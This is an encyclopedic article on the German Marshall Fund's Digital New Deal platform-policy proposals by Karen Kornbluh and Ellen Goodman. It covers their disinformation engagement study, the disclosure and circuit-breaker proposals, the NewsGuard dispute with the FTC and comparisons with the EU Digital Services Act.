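# The German Marshall Fund's Digital New Deal: the platform-policy proposals of Karen Kornbluh and Ellen Goodman

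## The campaign, its authors and the problem they described

The Digital New Deal was a campaign to change how the United States regulates platforms, the large services such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) that carry and rank other people's content. The German Marshall Fund of the United States, a Washington think tank that works on relations between America and Europe, ran the campaign. The fund launched it on 31 August 2020 as a yearlong effort to bring policymakers, technical experts and scholars together around specific reforms (German Marshall Fund, 2020). Most of those reforms came from earlier work by Karen Kornbluh and Ellen Goodman.

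Karen Kornbluh directed the fund's Digital Innovation and Democracy Initiative, the office behind the campaign. She had been Barack Obama's policy director in the Senate and later his ambassador to the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, where she led work on principles for internet policy. According to her Silicon Flatirons speaker profile, *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*, she later directed the National Artificial Intelligence Office and was the federal government's principal deputy chief technology officer. She held both posts until January 2025 and then became a distinguished fellow at MIT. Ellen P. Goodman, a professor at Rutgers Law School, co-founded its Institute for Information Policy & Law and was a non-resident senior fellow at the fund.

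The plan was older than the campaign. In the summer of 2019 Kornbluh and Goodman, in *Bringing Truth to the Internet*, an essay for the journal *Democracy*, proposed a new federal agency to oversee the platforms. Kornbluh and Goodman (2020), in *Safeguarding Digital Democracy*, worked the essay up into a policy "roadmap", which the fund published in March as the pandemic was spreading. After the August launch came #Tech2021, a collection of proposals, in November 2020, then a paper on public media in July 2021 and a list of sixteen "fixes" in September 2021. (Others, South Korea's government among them, used the name "Digital New Deal" for unrelated programmes.)

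### Old rules and new gatekeepers

Kornbluh and Goodman wanted to revisit Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. The section shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Someone libelled in a letter printed by a newspaper can sue both the newspaper and the letter's author, but if the same words appear in a Facebook post, that person can generally sue only the user who wrote them. The section also protects a service's decisions about which posts to remove or leave up.

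Policymakers built a system of self-regulation around this shield. Instead of rewriting offline law for the internet, they left companies to negotiate standards with civil society groups. "For some years, this worked well," Kornbluh and Goodman write in the roadmap, and they credit the arrangement with much of the early internet's openness. They object that the rules stayed the same after a handful of companies replaced the decentralised network for which Congress had written them.

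In Kornbluh and Goodman's account, those companies took over the news media's audience and advertising revenue without taking on its duties. American broadcasters had to disclose paid promotion after the "payola" scandals of the 1950s, when disc jockeys secretly took money to play songs. They also had to label political advertisements and file reports on who owned them. Newspapers voluntarily published mastheads and corrections and separated news from opinion. No comparable rules or customs bound the platforms. In the 2019 essay, Kornbluh and Goodman wrote that 60 percent of digital advertising went to Google and Facebook, and cited a Pew Research Center finding that newsroom employment fell by 45 percent between 2004 and 2017. They concede that other factors contributed to that fall.

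The other half of the diagnosis concerns ranking. Platforms sell advertising, so they train their algorithms to show people whatever will keep them clicking, commenting and scrolling. Material that provokes fear or anger does this well. The essay's example is an attack in Toronto, after which a false headline describing the perpetrator as "angry and Middle Eastern" drew far more clicks than an accurate one describing him as white. One headline is weak evidence of a general pattern. The essay has better evidence that a few sources account for most of the sharing. In a Knight Foundation study it cites, ten "fake news" and conspiracy outlets accounted for 65 percent of the tweets linking to such stories, and fifty for 89 percent. If that is right, a platform could considerably reduce the spread of these stories by changing how it treats a few dozen sites.

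The roadmap describes how a disinformation campaign, an organised effort to deceive the public, exploits such a system. A false story about the identity of a mass shooter might start on a hyper-partisan site. Organised accounts share it, an influencer tweets it, it starts trending, and a mainstream newsroom picks it up. The first site is often what Kornbluh and Goodman call a "Trojan horse" outlet, which looks like a news site but lacks journalistic practices such as bylines, mastheads, verification and corrections. They say campaigns also use political ads whose real sponsors stay hidden, fake accounts that push stories into trending lists, and secret groups that imitate grassroots movements. Each platform moderates by its own rules and discloses little about how it applies them, so a campaign can use the gaps between services to avoid moderation.

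Their plan has three aims. It would dampen the noise by updating offline protections and slowing viral sharing (they later proposed a "circuit breaker" for fast-growing posts). It would boost the signal of reliable news through a publicly funded "PBS of the Internet". And it would create accountability through a code of conduct that a new or existing agency would oversee. Section 230 protection might depend on compliance with the code.

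Throughout their proposals, Kornbluh and Goodman argue that the law should regulate "practices, not content". They had seen governments regulate content instead. Freedom House, which monitors political rights, had counted at least 17 countries that approved or proposed restrictions on online media in the name of fighting "fake news", and in Saudi Arabia this had become a pretext for silencing dissidents. Airlines must disclose flight data after an accident, and drug companies must disclose test results before selling a drug. Kornbluh and Goodman want similar rules for platforms. A regulator could then require a platform to show who paid for an advertisement, or how it ranks posts, without ruling on whether a post is true.

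The rule is easier to apply to the platforms themselves than to outlets. Anyone can check whether a site names its owner, but judging whether it verifies its stories partly requires judging the stories themselves.

### The engagement study

In October 2020, weeks before the presidential election, the German Marshall Fund tried to measure the problem in *New Study by Digital New Deal Finds Engagement with Deceptive Outlets Higher*, which combined data from two companies. NewsGuard, whose journalists rate the reliability of news sites, supplied its ratings. NewsWhip, which tracks social media, supplied counts of interactions (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook posts that linked to each site.

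NewsGuard scores sites out of 100 on nine criteria, awarding all or none of the points for each. The researchers based their categories on the two criteria worth the most points. They used the label "False Content Producers" for 396 sites that repeatedly published provably false content, which costs a site 22 points. They used "Manipulators" for another 325 that did not do this but failed to gather and present information responsibly, which costs 18 points. For comparison, they took 46 outlets that met all nine criteria.

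Between the third quarter of 2016 and the third quarter of 2020, interactions with False Content Producers rose by 102 percent and interactions with Manipulators by 293 percent, for a combined rise of 242 percent. Interactions with Manipulators grew from about 390 million to 1.52 billion, which was 84 percent of the 2020 total. These figures imply that the 2020 total was about 1.8 billion and that interactions with False Content Producers rose from roughly 140 million to 290 million. Manipulators therefore accounted for almost nine-tenths of the increase.

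| Facebook interactions, in millions | Q3 2016 | Q3 2020 | Q4 2020 | Q1 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Content Producers | about 140 | about 290 | 165 | 80 |
| Manipulators | 390 | 1,520 | 1,036 | 944 |
| Both groups | about 530 | about 1,810 | 1,201 | 1,024 |

(The "about" figures follow from the fund's percentages; the rest are its own counts, rounded.)

Interactions grew slowly until the end of 2019, then rose by 177 percent during 2020. They were also concentrated, as in the Knight study. Ten sites, all of them Manipulators, drew 62 percent of interactions. The fund concluded that adding friction to content from "a handful of the most dangerous sites" could cut disinformation dramatically.

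Axios' *Engagement with untrustworthy Facebook content doubles since 2016* has "doubles" in its headline and "tripled" in its text, but a rise of 242 percent means engagement reached nearly three and a half times its earlier level. Kornbluh told Axios that she had expected the outright false sites to decline and the merely misleading ones to grow, but that both had grown. She acknowledged to the reporter Davey Alba that the pandemic had increased engagement with all news outlets, but said that deceptive sites had outgrown legitimate ones such as Reuters and the Associated Press.

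Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Axios that engagement is the wrong measure of what most people see. He has a point, since a small group of devoted readers can generate many comments, and an angry comment counts the same as an approving one. A platform can also show a post to fewer people without this appearing in the engagement counts in any simple way. The German Marshall Fund acknowledged the problem in its next release, *Social Media Engagement with Deceptive Sites Reached Record Highs in 2020*, writing that its metrics "do not always correlate with prevalence" but were the best available. That is also fair, because Facebook knew how many people saw each link, while outsiders had to work with what they could count.

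The baseline is a more damaging problem. According to the same release, which covers the last quarter of 2020, Facebook interactions with all US-based sites had grown by 75 percent since the third quarter of 2016. Interactions with Manipulators had grown by 165 percent, and those with False Content Producers, the outlets that publish outright falsehoods, by only 21 percent. Calculated from the fund's totals, the False Content Producers' share of all interactions with US sites fell from nearly 5 percent to a little over 3 percent, while the Manipulators' share rose from about 13 percent to 20 percent. By this measure, Kornbluh's original expectation was correct. The two groups' combined share rose from around 18 percent to just under 24 percent, which is a real increase but a much less alarming one than 242 percent.

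The result therefore depends on the Manipulators, especially Fox News, which was by far the most popular site in the October study and received about a fifth of all Manipulator interactions in the last quarter of 2020. NewsGuard failed it on responsible presentation, for instance over claims that hydroxychloroquine protects against the coronavirus. But the German Marshall Fund itself noted that Fox corrected its errors, labelled its advertising and disclosed its ownership. It is hard to see how such an outlet "masquerades" as journalism in the roadmap's sense. The sites that best fit the Trojan horse definition were a network of more than 1,200 imitation local newspapers, mostly filled with machine-generated articles, which researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center had traced to five linked organisations. About 150 of them were in the sample, and they barely affected the totals. Slowing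 the spread of the biggest sites would therefore have meant slowing Fox News and Breitbart because of how they present the news, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against judging content.

NewsGuard began work in 2018, so it had no ratings from 2016, and the researchers applied each site's September 2020 rating to every earlier quarter. A hoax site that flourished in 2016 and then closed would probably be missing from the sample, which makes the 2016 figure too low. A site founded in 2018 could only add to the growth. Sites that were respectable in 2016 and deteriorated later have the opposite effect, and nobody has worked out the net result. Ratings also change. In March 2021 NewsGuard decided that the Western Journal did present information responsibly, and the fund removed it from the list of Manipulators. In partial defence of the method, the fund reported that most of the top deceptive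 sites in its Twitter data already existed in early 2018, and that shares per article had also risen.

The University of Michigan's Iffy Quotient, which also uses NewsGuard's ratings, by contrast peaked in 2017. It measures the percentage of each day's 5,000 most popular articles that comes from sites scoring below 60. The two measures do not strictly contradict each other, because the Iffy Quotient is a share rather than a total and leaves out any Manipulator with a passing grade. (A site that failed only the test of responsible presentation would score 82.) Together with the fund's later baseline, though, the Iffy Quotient supports a modest reading of the October study, in which partisan outlets with poor standards gained considerable ground on Facebook between 2016 and 2020 and the worst fabricators did not keep pace.

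### After the election

On Twitter, False Content Producers did gain. The fund counted shares by verified accounts, which then belonged mostly to prominent people and organisations. In the last quarter of 2020, these accounts shared links to deceptive sites a record 47 million times, nearly a third of all their shares of links to US sites. Since early 2018, their shares of links to False Content Producers had almost tripled, while their shares of links to all US sites had grown by 14 percent. Of the 100 top-performing articles from deceptive sites, 62 included false claims of voter fraud.

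The German Marshall Fund's *Engagement with Deceptive Sites on Facebook and Twitter Dropped*, which covers the first quarter of 2021, records a 60 percent drop in engagement with these sites on Twitter. Their portion of shares by verified accounts halved, from 30 percent to 15. On Facebook, interactions with deceptive sites fell by 15 percent, about the same as for all US sites. Interactions with False Content Producers fell by 51 percent there and ended the quarter below their 2016 level, so the doubling that had made news in October was gone within six months. Engagement had now fallen for three quarters in a row, so it was already past its peak when the October study came out.

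The steepest drop in sharing in the fund's data followed a wave of account suspensions, the kind of case-by-case decision that Kornbluh and Goodman thought inferior to changes in design. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January, Twitter suspended Donald Trump, the lawyers Lin Wood and Sidney Powell, and many accounts devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory. These accounts had driven much of the sharing. On Facebook, Trump's page alone had produced 11 percent of Breitbart's interactions in the last quarter of 2020, through 64 links. Other causes may have contributed to the drop. Interest in the election was already fading, and shares of the Gateway Pundit, a leading source of fraud claims, began to fall before Twitter suspended its editor. Facebook had also changed its ranking in January to favour original reporting, which is closer to what Kornbluh and Goodman had in mind.

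### The dispute over NewsGuard

All these figures depend on NewsGuard's view of which sites are deceptive, and many conservatives reject that view. The top five sites in each of the fund's two categories leaned conservative, though left-leaning sites appeared in both. Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, said in December 2024 that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. A month earlier, Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission had accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". The ratings can affect a site's revenue as well as its reputation, because advertisers use them to decide where their ads appear. In a story on the website of the radio station WJBC, a host at the conservative channel Newsmax complained that advertising agencies could use NewsGuard to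 block companies like his.

NewsGuard says that its criteria are public and apolitical, and that it has critics on the left too. In a petition to the FTC, it pointed to a defamation suit by the left-wing site Consortium News, which a federal court dismissed. FIRE, the free-speech group that represents the company, adds that some of the conservative sites seeking government action score lower than their conservative competitors. These differences show that NewsGuard does not mark down every conservative outlet, but not whether it distinguishes responsible from irresponsible presentation evenhandedly. The fund's Manipulator category depends on that distinction.

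According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC ordered NewsGuard on 20 May 2025 to hand over records on its ratings, methods and communications going back to 2018, and the company produced more than 41,000 pages. In September 2025 the agency approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on terms that effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling both steps retaliation for protected speech (NewsGuard 2026). The FTC says its orders protect competition by stopping the largest agencies from agreeing on common "brand safety" standards or restricting advertising on politically biased criteria.

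The FTC withdrew its demand for records in April 2026, telling the court that settlements with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, had resolved the matter. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* explains that these agencies may not consider a media company's political or ideological viewpoints when they buy advertising space, except at a client's direction. The settlements also bar them from directing advertising money based on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser asks. Kornbluh and Goodman wanted platforms to make adherence to journalistic standards visible to readers.

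NewsGuard replied that the settlements had widened the harm. Judge Dabney Friedrich still denied a preliminary injunction that month because the company had not shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) covered the hearing on 6 October 2026, where NewsGuard's lawyer argued that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects private parties. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, the judges asked what kind of harm the FTC had done.

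## Opening platform records and slowing viral posts

The German Marshall Fund counted likes and comments because the platforms kept better data to themselves. Much of the plan would have forced the platforms to share that data. Kornbluh and Goodman set out disclosure rules in the roadmap, and the Fund's September 2021 list, *Immediate Bipartisan Fixes for Social Media*, repeats most of them with some changes.

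| Rule | Who discloses | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box data recorder | Platforms | Moderation decisions, policy changes, traffic, archived disinformation takedowns | Researchers, civil society groups or a government agency |
| Third-party audits | Outside auditors | How a platform enforces its own terms of service | The public |
| Political advertising file | Platforms with at least 50 million monthly users | Buyer, rates, dates, views and target audience of each ad | Anyone, through a searchable archive |
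| "Know your customer" checks | Advertisers | The real funders behind an ad | The platform, and through it the public |
| "Nutrition labels" | Platforms and news outlets | Who funds an outlet, whether an account is automated, whether a video is altered | Users, beside the content |

### The data recorder

The recorder is named after the flight recorders that National Transportation Safety Board investigators recover after a crash to work out what happened. The Federal Aviation Administration uses their findings to update its safety rules. Kornbluh and Goodman point out that nobody can investigate a disinformation campaign this way. The public knows the details of Russia's 2016 campaign only because the Senate Intelligence Committee and the special counsel Robert Mueller collected the data. Transparency reports from the platforms rarely show which policies the platforms enforced, against whom,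 or how often.

The comparison with a flight recorder is limited because people disagree about what counts as a disinformation campaign, whereas a plane crash is obvious. Someone would therefore have to decide when to open a platform's records. Its traffic logs also cover what millions of private people read, while a flight recorder covers a crew and its instruments. Kornbluh and Goodman ask for "privacy-protected" access but don't specify how it would work.

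Goodman had gone into more detail a month before the roadmap, in *Digital Information Fidelity and Friction*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. She wanted auditors to see a platform's decisions not to act, such as leaving up a post that users have flagged. She also wanted them to see the reach of heavily promoted content, the experiments that platforms and advertisers run on users, and a log of every change to ranking policy.

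Platforms' voluntary efforts to share data with researchers had gone badly. In April 2018 Facebook announced that it would give traffic data to researchers at Social Science One, a new consortium. The researchers received it in February 2020, after publicly complaining of "eternal delays and barriers". In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, which an Italian researcher had discovered by comparing the files with a report Facebook had published. Twitter promised in 2018 to work with two outside teams on making its conversations more civil, but one of them never reached a data agreement with the company.

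*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) examined about a billion posts from the months around the 2020 election. Even though several of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, the company did not provide details of the emergency measures it had taken around the vote when the academics on the team asked for them. The team instead pieced together a timeline from leaks and press reports. A recorder that logged policy changes would have given them this information directly.

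### Advertisements, labels and defaults

American broadcasters keep public files on who bought political airtime and what they paid. The Honest Ads Act, which Senators Mark Warner, Amy Klobuchar and John McCain introduced in 2017, would require large platforms to keep similar records for ads about single issues as well as candidates. Google and Facebook had built their own ad libraries, but both libraries malfunctioned in the days before Britain's 2019 election. Kornbluh and Goodman therefore wanted an archive that outside software could search and sort, and that included posts campaigns pay influencers to write.

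A group that hides its donors can satisfy a disclosure rule by giving an opaque corporate name, which leaves the archive of little use. The roadmap would therefore have platforms check who is really paying, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering.

Disclosure probably would not change many votes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Researchers removed political ads from the feeds of a random subset for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. If removing the ads does so little, naming their sponsors is unlikely to do more. The archive is easier to justify as a way for reporters, rivals and regulators to detect illegal or foreign funding.

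Kornbluh and Goodman cite conflicting research on labels. The roadmap would place an expert credibility rating beside everything a platform presents as news, and cites a study in which such ratings did the most to change people's beliefs about false stories. Goodman's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites research in which warnings on false headlines didn't affect their credibility, or even led people to share them more. By 2021 the fund had left out the rating and proposed labels showing who funds an outlet, where to find its standards, and whether an article is presented as news or opinion. These labels better fit the rule of regulating "practices, not content".

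Labels are one example of what Kornbluh and Goodman call "light patterns", designs that give users information and a real choice. Dark patterns manipulate users, as when a cookie notice offers only "learn more" as an alternative to "accept". The most important light patterns are defaults. Unless users opted in, platforms could not let third parties collect their data, test content on them or target them with ads. Algorithms also would not rank feeds by default. Users would choose a system such as chronological order, much as shoppers sort products by price.

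Meta and outside academics tested a chronological feed in 2020. Users who received it spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and moved to other platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, according to the experiment's published results, presumably because Meta's ranking had been demoting some of it. A chronological feed may be fairer to users, but it does not solve the problem of disinformation.

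### How the circuit breaker would work

Goodman's theory of friction starts from the slowness of older media. Distribution was expensive, and a newspaper or broadcaster sent everyone the same message, so people had time to weigh it and a lie faced a large audience that might expose it. Platforms removed these obstacles. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Goodman argues that disclosure alone cannot make up for the loss, because too many messages arrive too fast for people to use the labels. She proposes new friction to protect "cognitive autonomy", people's ability to reason for themselves. This could be delays before sharing, taxes on data or advertising, or "virality disruptors", which would require a platform to interrupt a post once it reached a set level of circulation and have a person check it against the law and the platform's rules.

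*Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation*, which Slate first published on 21 August 2020, proposes a review of any post that reaches 100,000 interactions within 12 hours. Goodman and Kornbluh chose this threshold using NewsWhip data on the 300 top-performing new Facebook posts from public pages in a 12-hour period, repeated for different days. They looked for the level of interaction that separated a few "superspreading" posts from the rest. Roughly one public-page post in 10,000 reached the threshold. People could still view a post during the review, but anyone trying to share it would get a notice that it was under review. Reviewers would then remove the post or release it.

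A milder version appears in the Center for American Progress' *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation* (2020), which credits Goodman with the idea. In this version, the platform stops recommending a fast-growing post about the coronavirus but lets people keep sharing it, perhaps with a warning that nobody has checked it yet. The think tank worried that such warnings might cast doubt on accurate posts too. Kornbluh described the milder version to the press that October.

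The authors' main example is "America's Frontline Doctors", a July 2020 video that promoted hydroxychloroquine as a miracle cure for Covid-19 and drew 20 million views on Facebook in 12 hours. They write that their trigger would have stopped it "in the first few hours". But the trigger counts interactions, not views. If one viewer in 50 reacted, commented or shared, the video would have tripped the breaker at five million views. If one in 20 did, it would have tripped at two million. At either rate, the breaker could have prevented most of the video's early spread, but only after millions of views.

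Goodman and Kornbluh modelled the idea on the New York Stock Exchange, which halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls at least 7 percent below its previous close. That halt applies to everyone and ends without any review of individual trades. The proposed breaker would stop a single post until a reviewer had judged it, so only the trigger would be independent of content. They also briefly mention an alternative closer to the stock market rule, in which a platform throttles all sharing past a certain threshold.

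They also concede that a threshold of 100,000 interactions would "in many cases be too high", especially for misinformation from low-trust sites, and that the circuit breaker could work only alongside other measures. The 2021 list keeps the 12-hour window but gives no threshold.

### Pausing true stories and missing false ones

Facebook was piloting a similar tool when the Slate article appeared. In October 2020 it reduced the distribution of a New York Post story about Joe Biden's son Hunter while fact-checkers reviewed it. Roberts (2020), in *Facebook’s new tool to stop fake news is a game changer*, called this the tool's first prominent use and described the story as "most likely fake". But federal prosecutors used the laptop behind the story as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress that year that the company should not have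 demoted the story.

Facebook picked out this story itself, so the episode is more a warning about who reviews posts than about an automatic threshold. Facebook also didn't provide the data needed to judge the tool more widely. A spokesperson gave Roberts no figures on how often the company used it and did not explain why it had failed to slow four false election stories, one of which had nearly three million views.

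The study by González-Bailón and colleagues can be used to estimate how many posts a breaker would pause. Between July 2020 and the end of January 2021, about 12.1 million posts gained at least 100 reshares, and 1.6 percent of these, or around 190,000, passed a million views. That is about 900 a day, which seems manageable for a company of Facebook's size. The study's percentages imply that fact-checkers had rated at most about 600 of them false, so a breaker set at a million views would have paused around 300 other posts for every one rated false. The real ratio was probably lower, because fact-checkers examined only a small part of what circulated. The estimate also uses a threshold of a million views, which is not the same as 100,000 interactions. Still, most of the posts a breaker paused would be harmless, and some would be urgent news.

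Speed is also a poor sign of falsehood. On Facebook in 2020, posts rated false spread more slowly than others, through long chains of people resharing from one another. Ordinary users started 89 percent of them, though false posts from pages reached a larger audience on average. Goodman and Kornbluh based their threshold on public pages, the only Facebook posts available to them through NewsWhip, so their data missed the accounts where most of this material began. The researchers suspect that Facebook's rules shaped the pattern, because at that time the company penalised pages and groups that repeatedly shared misinformation, but not individual users.

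A rumour can also spread widely without any single post becoming very large. In September 2020, false claims that left-wing activists had started Oregon's wildfires tied up police and emergency dispatchers. According to MPR News' *Can circuit breakers stop viral rumors on Facebook, Twitter?* (2020), Facebook began removing the posts at least three days after the claims began spreading, by which time hundreds of thousands of people had seen them. Kornbluh's team still found them days later in large private groups. She concluded that the platforms were "waiting too long". That seems right, but individual posts might never have reached a national trigger of 100,000 interactions. The Slate article does suggest separate local triggers for local misinformation.

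The best evidence for the breaker comes from the same Facebook data. Around the election, the company introduced emergency measures, including one it called a "virality circuit breaker". Daily views of widely shared posts rated false fell from about 50 million in July to nearly zero just before election day. They jumped the day after the vote, fell again, and rose in December as Facebook withdrew the measures. González-Bailón and colleagues think moderation is the simplest explanation, since interest in politics should have been rising before the vote. But the decline began months before the emergency measures, and Facebook introduced many of them together, so nobody can say how much the breaker contributed.

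Experiments on smaller kinds of friction are more controlled, though further from real platforms. In Lisa Fazio's online experiment, *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, participants who had to explain why a headline was true or false were less willing to share false headlines but no less willing to share true ones. In autumn 2020 Twitter prompted people to add a comment before retweeting. Sharing fell by about a fifth, but many of the extra comments were a single word, and Twitter dropped the prompt. WhatsApp had more success with a hard limit. After it allowed users to forward "highly forwarded" messages to only one chat at a time, it reported a 70 percent drop in those messages, according to the Center for American Progress. That figure covers all highly forwarded messages, so it doesn't show how much the limit reduced rumours.

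*Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), by Laura Jahn, Vincent Hendricks and colleagues, helps to explain these results by simulating users who share posts of varying quality. It was published in a journal in 2025. In the simulation, friction alone reduced the number of posts but did not improve their average quality. A small amount of friction improved quality significantly when users also learned to recognise good content, for instance from a short lesson on the platform's standards. The University of Copenhagen (2025) announced that a field test would come next.

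Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, simulated bans on users who spread misinformation, with a model fitted to some 820,000 Italian tweets and retweets about vaccines. They measured a ban's effect in two ways, by deleting the banned users' activity from the record afterwards and by banning the users while the simulation ran. Across 30 simulated networks, when the researchers used their best methods of choosing whom to ban, the live bans were less effective than the deletions suggested, because the remaining users reshared other low-quality posts. The study did not test a circuit breaker, but the claim that a trigger would have stopped the Frontline Doctors video is also a calculation on past data, and it leaves out people who would have uploaded the video again.

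### American limits and the European law

Laws that compel disclosure are easier to defend under the First Amendment than laws that suppress speech, but American courts have still struck down some disclosure laws. A federal appeals court ruled for newspapers that challenged a Maryland law requiring online publishers to disclose details of the political ads they carried. In 2024 another appeals court held that California probably could not make platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A data recorder would raise a similar question if it forced companies to explain their policies, and perhaps a less serious one if it only logged what they did.

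*Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) defends mandatory friction under the doctrine that lets a city limit a loudspeaker's volume regardless of what the speaker says. A flat limit on resharing might qualify, but a legal duty to hold a post while someone judges its content looks much less like a volume limit. The Supreme Court made such a duty harder to defend in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where it wrote that platforms engage in expression when they compile and rank feeds by their own standards. Platforms could still install a circuit breaker voluntarily, and the fund described its 2021 fixes as "mostly not requiring legislation".

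Congress has not passed the main transparency bills. The House approved the Honest Ads Act in 2019 and 2021 as part of a larger voting-rights bill, which the Senate never passed. The Federal Election Commission extended sponsorship notices to more paid online political ads from March 2023, but its rule creates no archive. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which a bipartisan group of senators announced in 2021, would have required platforms to supply data for research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. Nathaniel Persily, a co-founder of Social Science One, had drafted a forerunner of the bill. Senators reintroduced it in 2023, but it expired with that Congress without a vote.

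The European Union's Digital Services Act is the law in force that most resembles the plan. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for a yearly independent audit and keep a searchable archive of all their advertisements, political or not. Each entry shows who paid, whom the ad targeted and how many people it reached, but not how much the ad cost. The act also bans manipulative interface design and requires these platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but it does not make that feed the default. It does not prescribe a circuit breaker, but it requires these platforms to assess the risks their services create and choose measures to reduce them.

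Researchers who study those risks can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. Since October 2025 they have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European base. The regulator checks their independence, funding and data security before it sends the platform a formal request. That same month the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok made public data too hard for researchers to obtain. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for an inadequate ad archive and for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its own ad archive.

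Strict rules on political ads can also lead platforms to stop carrying them. Google stopped running political ads in Washington State in 2018 and in Canada in 2019 after new disclosure laws. Google and Meta did the same across the EU in autumn 2025, when a separate regulation on political advertising took effect.

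## The regulator, the code of conduct and conditional liability protection

Under the Digital Services Act, regulators can demand a platform's data and fine it if it refuses. No American agency has comparable powers over platforms. Kornbluh and Goodman proposed one, the Digital Democracy Agency, in the 2019 essay, and in the roadmap they made it part of a larger plan. Platforms and civil society groups would write a common code of conduct, and the platforms would share data showing whether they were following it. A public body would enforce the code, and a platform that ignored it might lose the protection of Section 230.

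Kornbluh and Goodman combined these parts because they expected each to fail alone. Companies put the market first, an agency is too slow to work out operational details, and civil society groups lack the money and data to hold a platform to its promises. Courts act only after the harm and don't audit whether a company has changed. Self-regulation worked in the 1990s partly because companies feared the government would otherwise step in. But it did not always succeed. For example, privacy advocates and advertisers later failed to agree on "Do Not Track" rules for websites.

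### The Digital Democracy Agency

In the essay, Kornbluh and Goodman modelled the agency's procedures on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. The new agency would be independent of the president. It would publish its data, do its own research, write and enforce rules, and keep revising them as software companies revise their products. They were willing to put it inside the FTC if Congress changed the FTC's founding law, but they thought the FTC was too weak as it stood. The FTC had only five full-time technologists and 40 full-time employees working on privacy and data security, compared with about 500 employees at Britain's data protection office.

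Most of the agency's work would concern advertising records, user controls and privacy, but it would also have duties on AI. It would write transparency rules so that people could ask for an explanation of a machine's decision and for a human to review it. It could also audit algorithms for discrimination in housing, employment and credit. Kornbluh and Goodman cover all this in one sentence and do not say which decisions would qualify or what an explanation would have to contain. The audits still have a clearer basis than much of the plan, because American law already prohibits discrimination in lending, renting and hiring, which would give auditors a standard to apply, whereas no such standard exists for disinformation.

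An agency that works closely with an industry can end up serving it, a problem known as regulatory capture. To guard against this, the roadmap would have the agency publish data on outcomes, shame companies that did badly, take complaints from the public online, and disclose whom its staff met. The agency would also pay enough to attract engineers and restrict their lobbying after they left.

### The retreat from a new agency

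| | Regulator | Code | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, summer 2019 | New agency, possibly inside the FTC | Industry best practices, with the agency as backstop | Agency might study a "modest claw-back" |
| Roadmap, March 2020 | New agency or existing ones | Platforms negotiate it with civil society | Several options, including a safe harbour |
| Launch statement, August 2020 | None named | "Accountable cross-platform codes of conduct" | Absent |
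| #Tech2021 summary and ten reforms, from November 2020 | No new agency needed | Biggest platforms write one, with a circuit breaker | Absent |
| Sixteen fixes, September 2021 | No new agency | No general code | Absent |
| Kornbluh's testimony, December 2021 | Existing regulators, including the FTC | Best-practices framework | Safe harbour and narrower immunity |

In July 2019 Kornbluh and Goodman repeated their call for "a new expert regulatory body" in a German Marshall Fund opinion article, *How to Regulate the Internet*. Eight months later they wrote in the roadmap that an existing agency, or several together, could do the job. The fund then launched the campaign without mentioning an agency. In the introduction to *#Tech2021*, it promised that the ideas "do not require new federal agencies or a dramatic reorganization". It used the same point to promote the collection to the incoming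 Biden administration in *GMF Digital Releases Collection of Immediate Tech Reforms* (2020).

The likely reason is that the political obstacles to a stand-alone agency seemed too great in the short term. A group of former officials, executives and academics gave this reason openly a few months later in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Recommendations to the Biden Administration On Regulating Disinformation and Other Harmful Content* (2021), which called a stand-alone agency "ideal" but proposed a Digital Bureau within the FTC instead.

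The proposed AI duties also changed. In a brief for #Tech2021, Rashida Richardson proposed a moratorium on predictive analytics in government (software that forecasts, for example, who is likely to commit a crime) while researchers studied whether it worked. Agencies would disclose every year which systems they had bought or used with federal money, and would also assess the algorithms' risks. The brief covers government software, whereas the 2019 audits would have covered private lenders, landlords and employers. In another brief, R. David Edelman urged governments to turn ethical principles for AI into working policy before failures destroyed public confidence. By September 2021 the German Marshall Fund was asking for greater transparency and "explainability" only for algorithms that target children, under a privacy law that the FTC already enforced.

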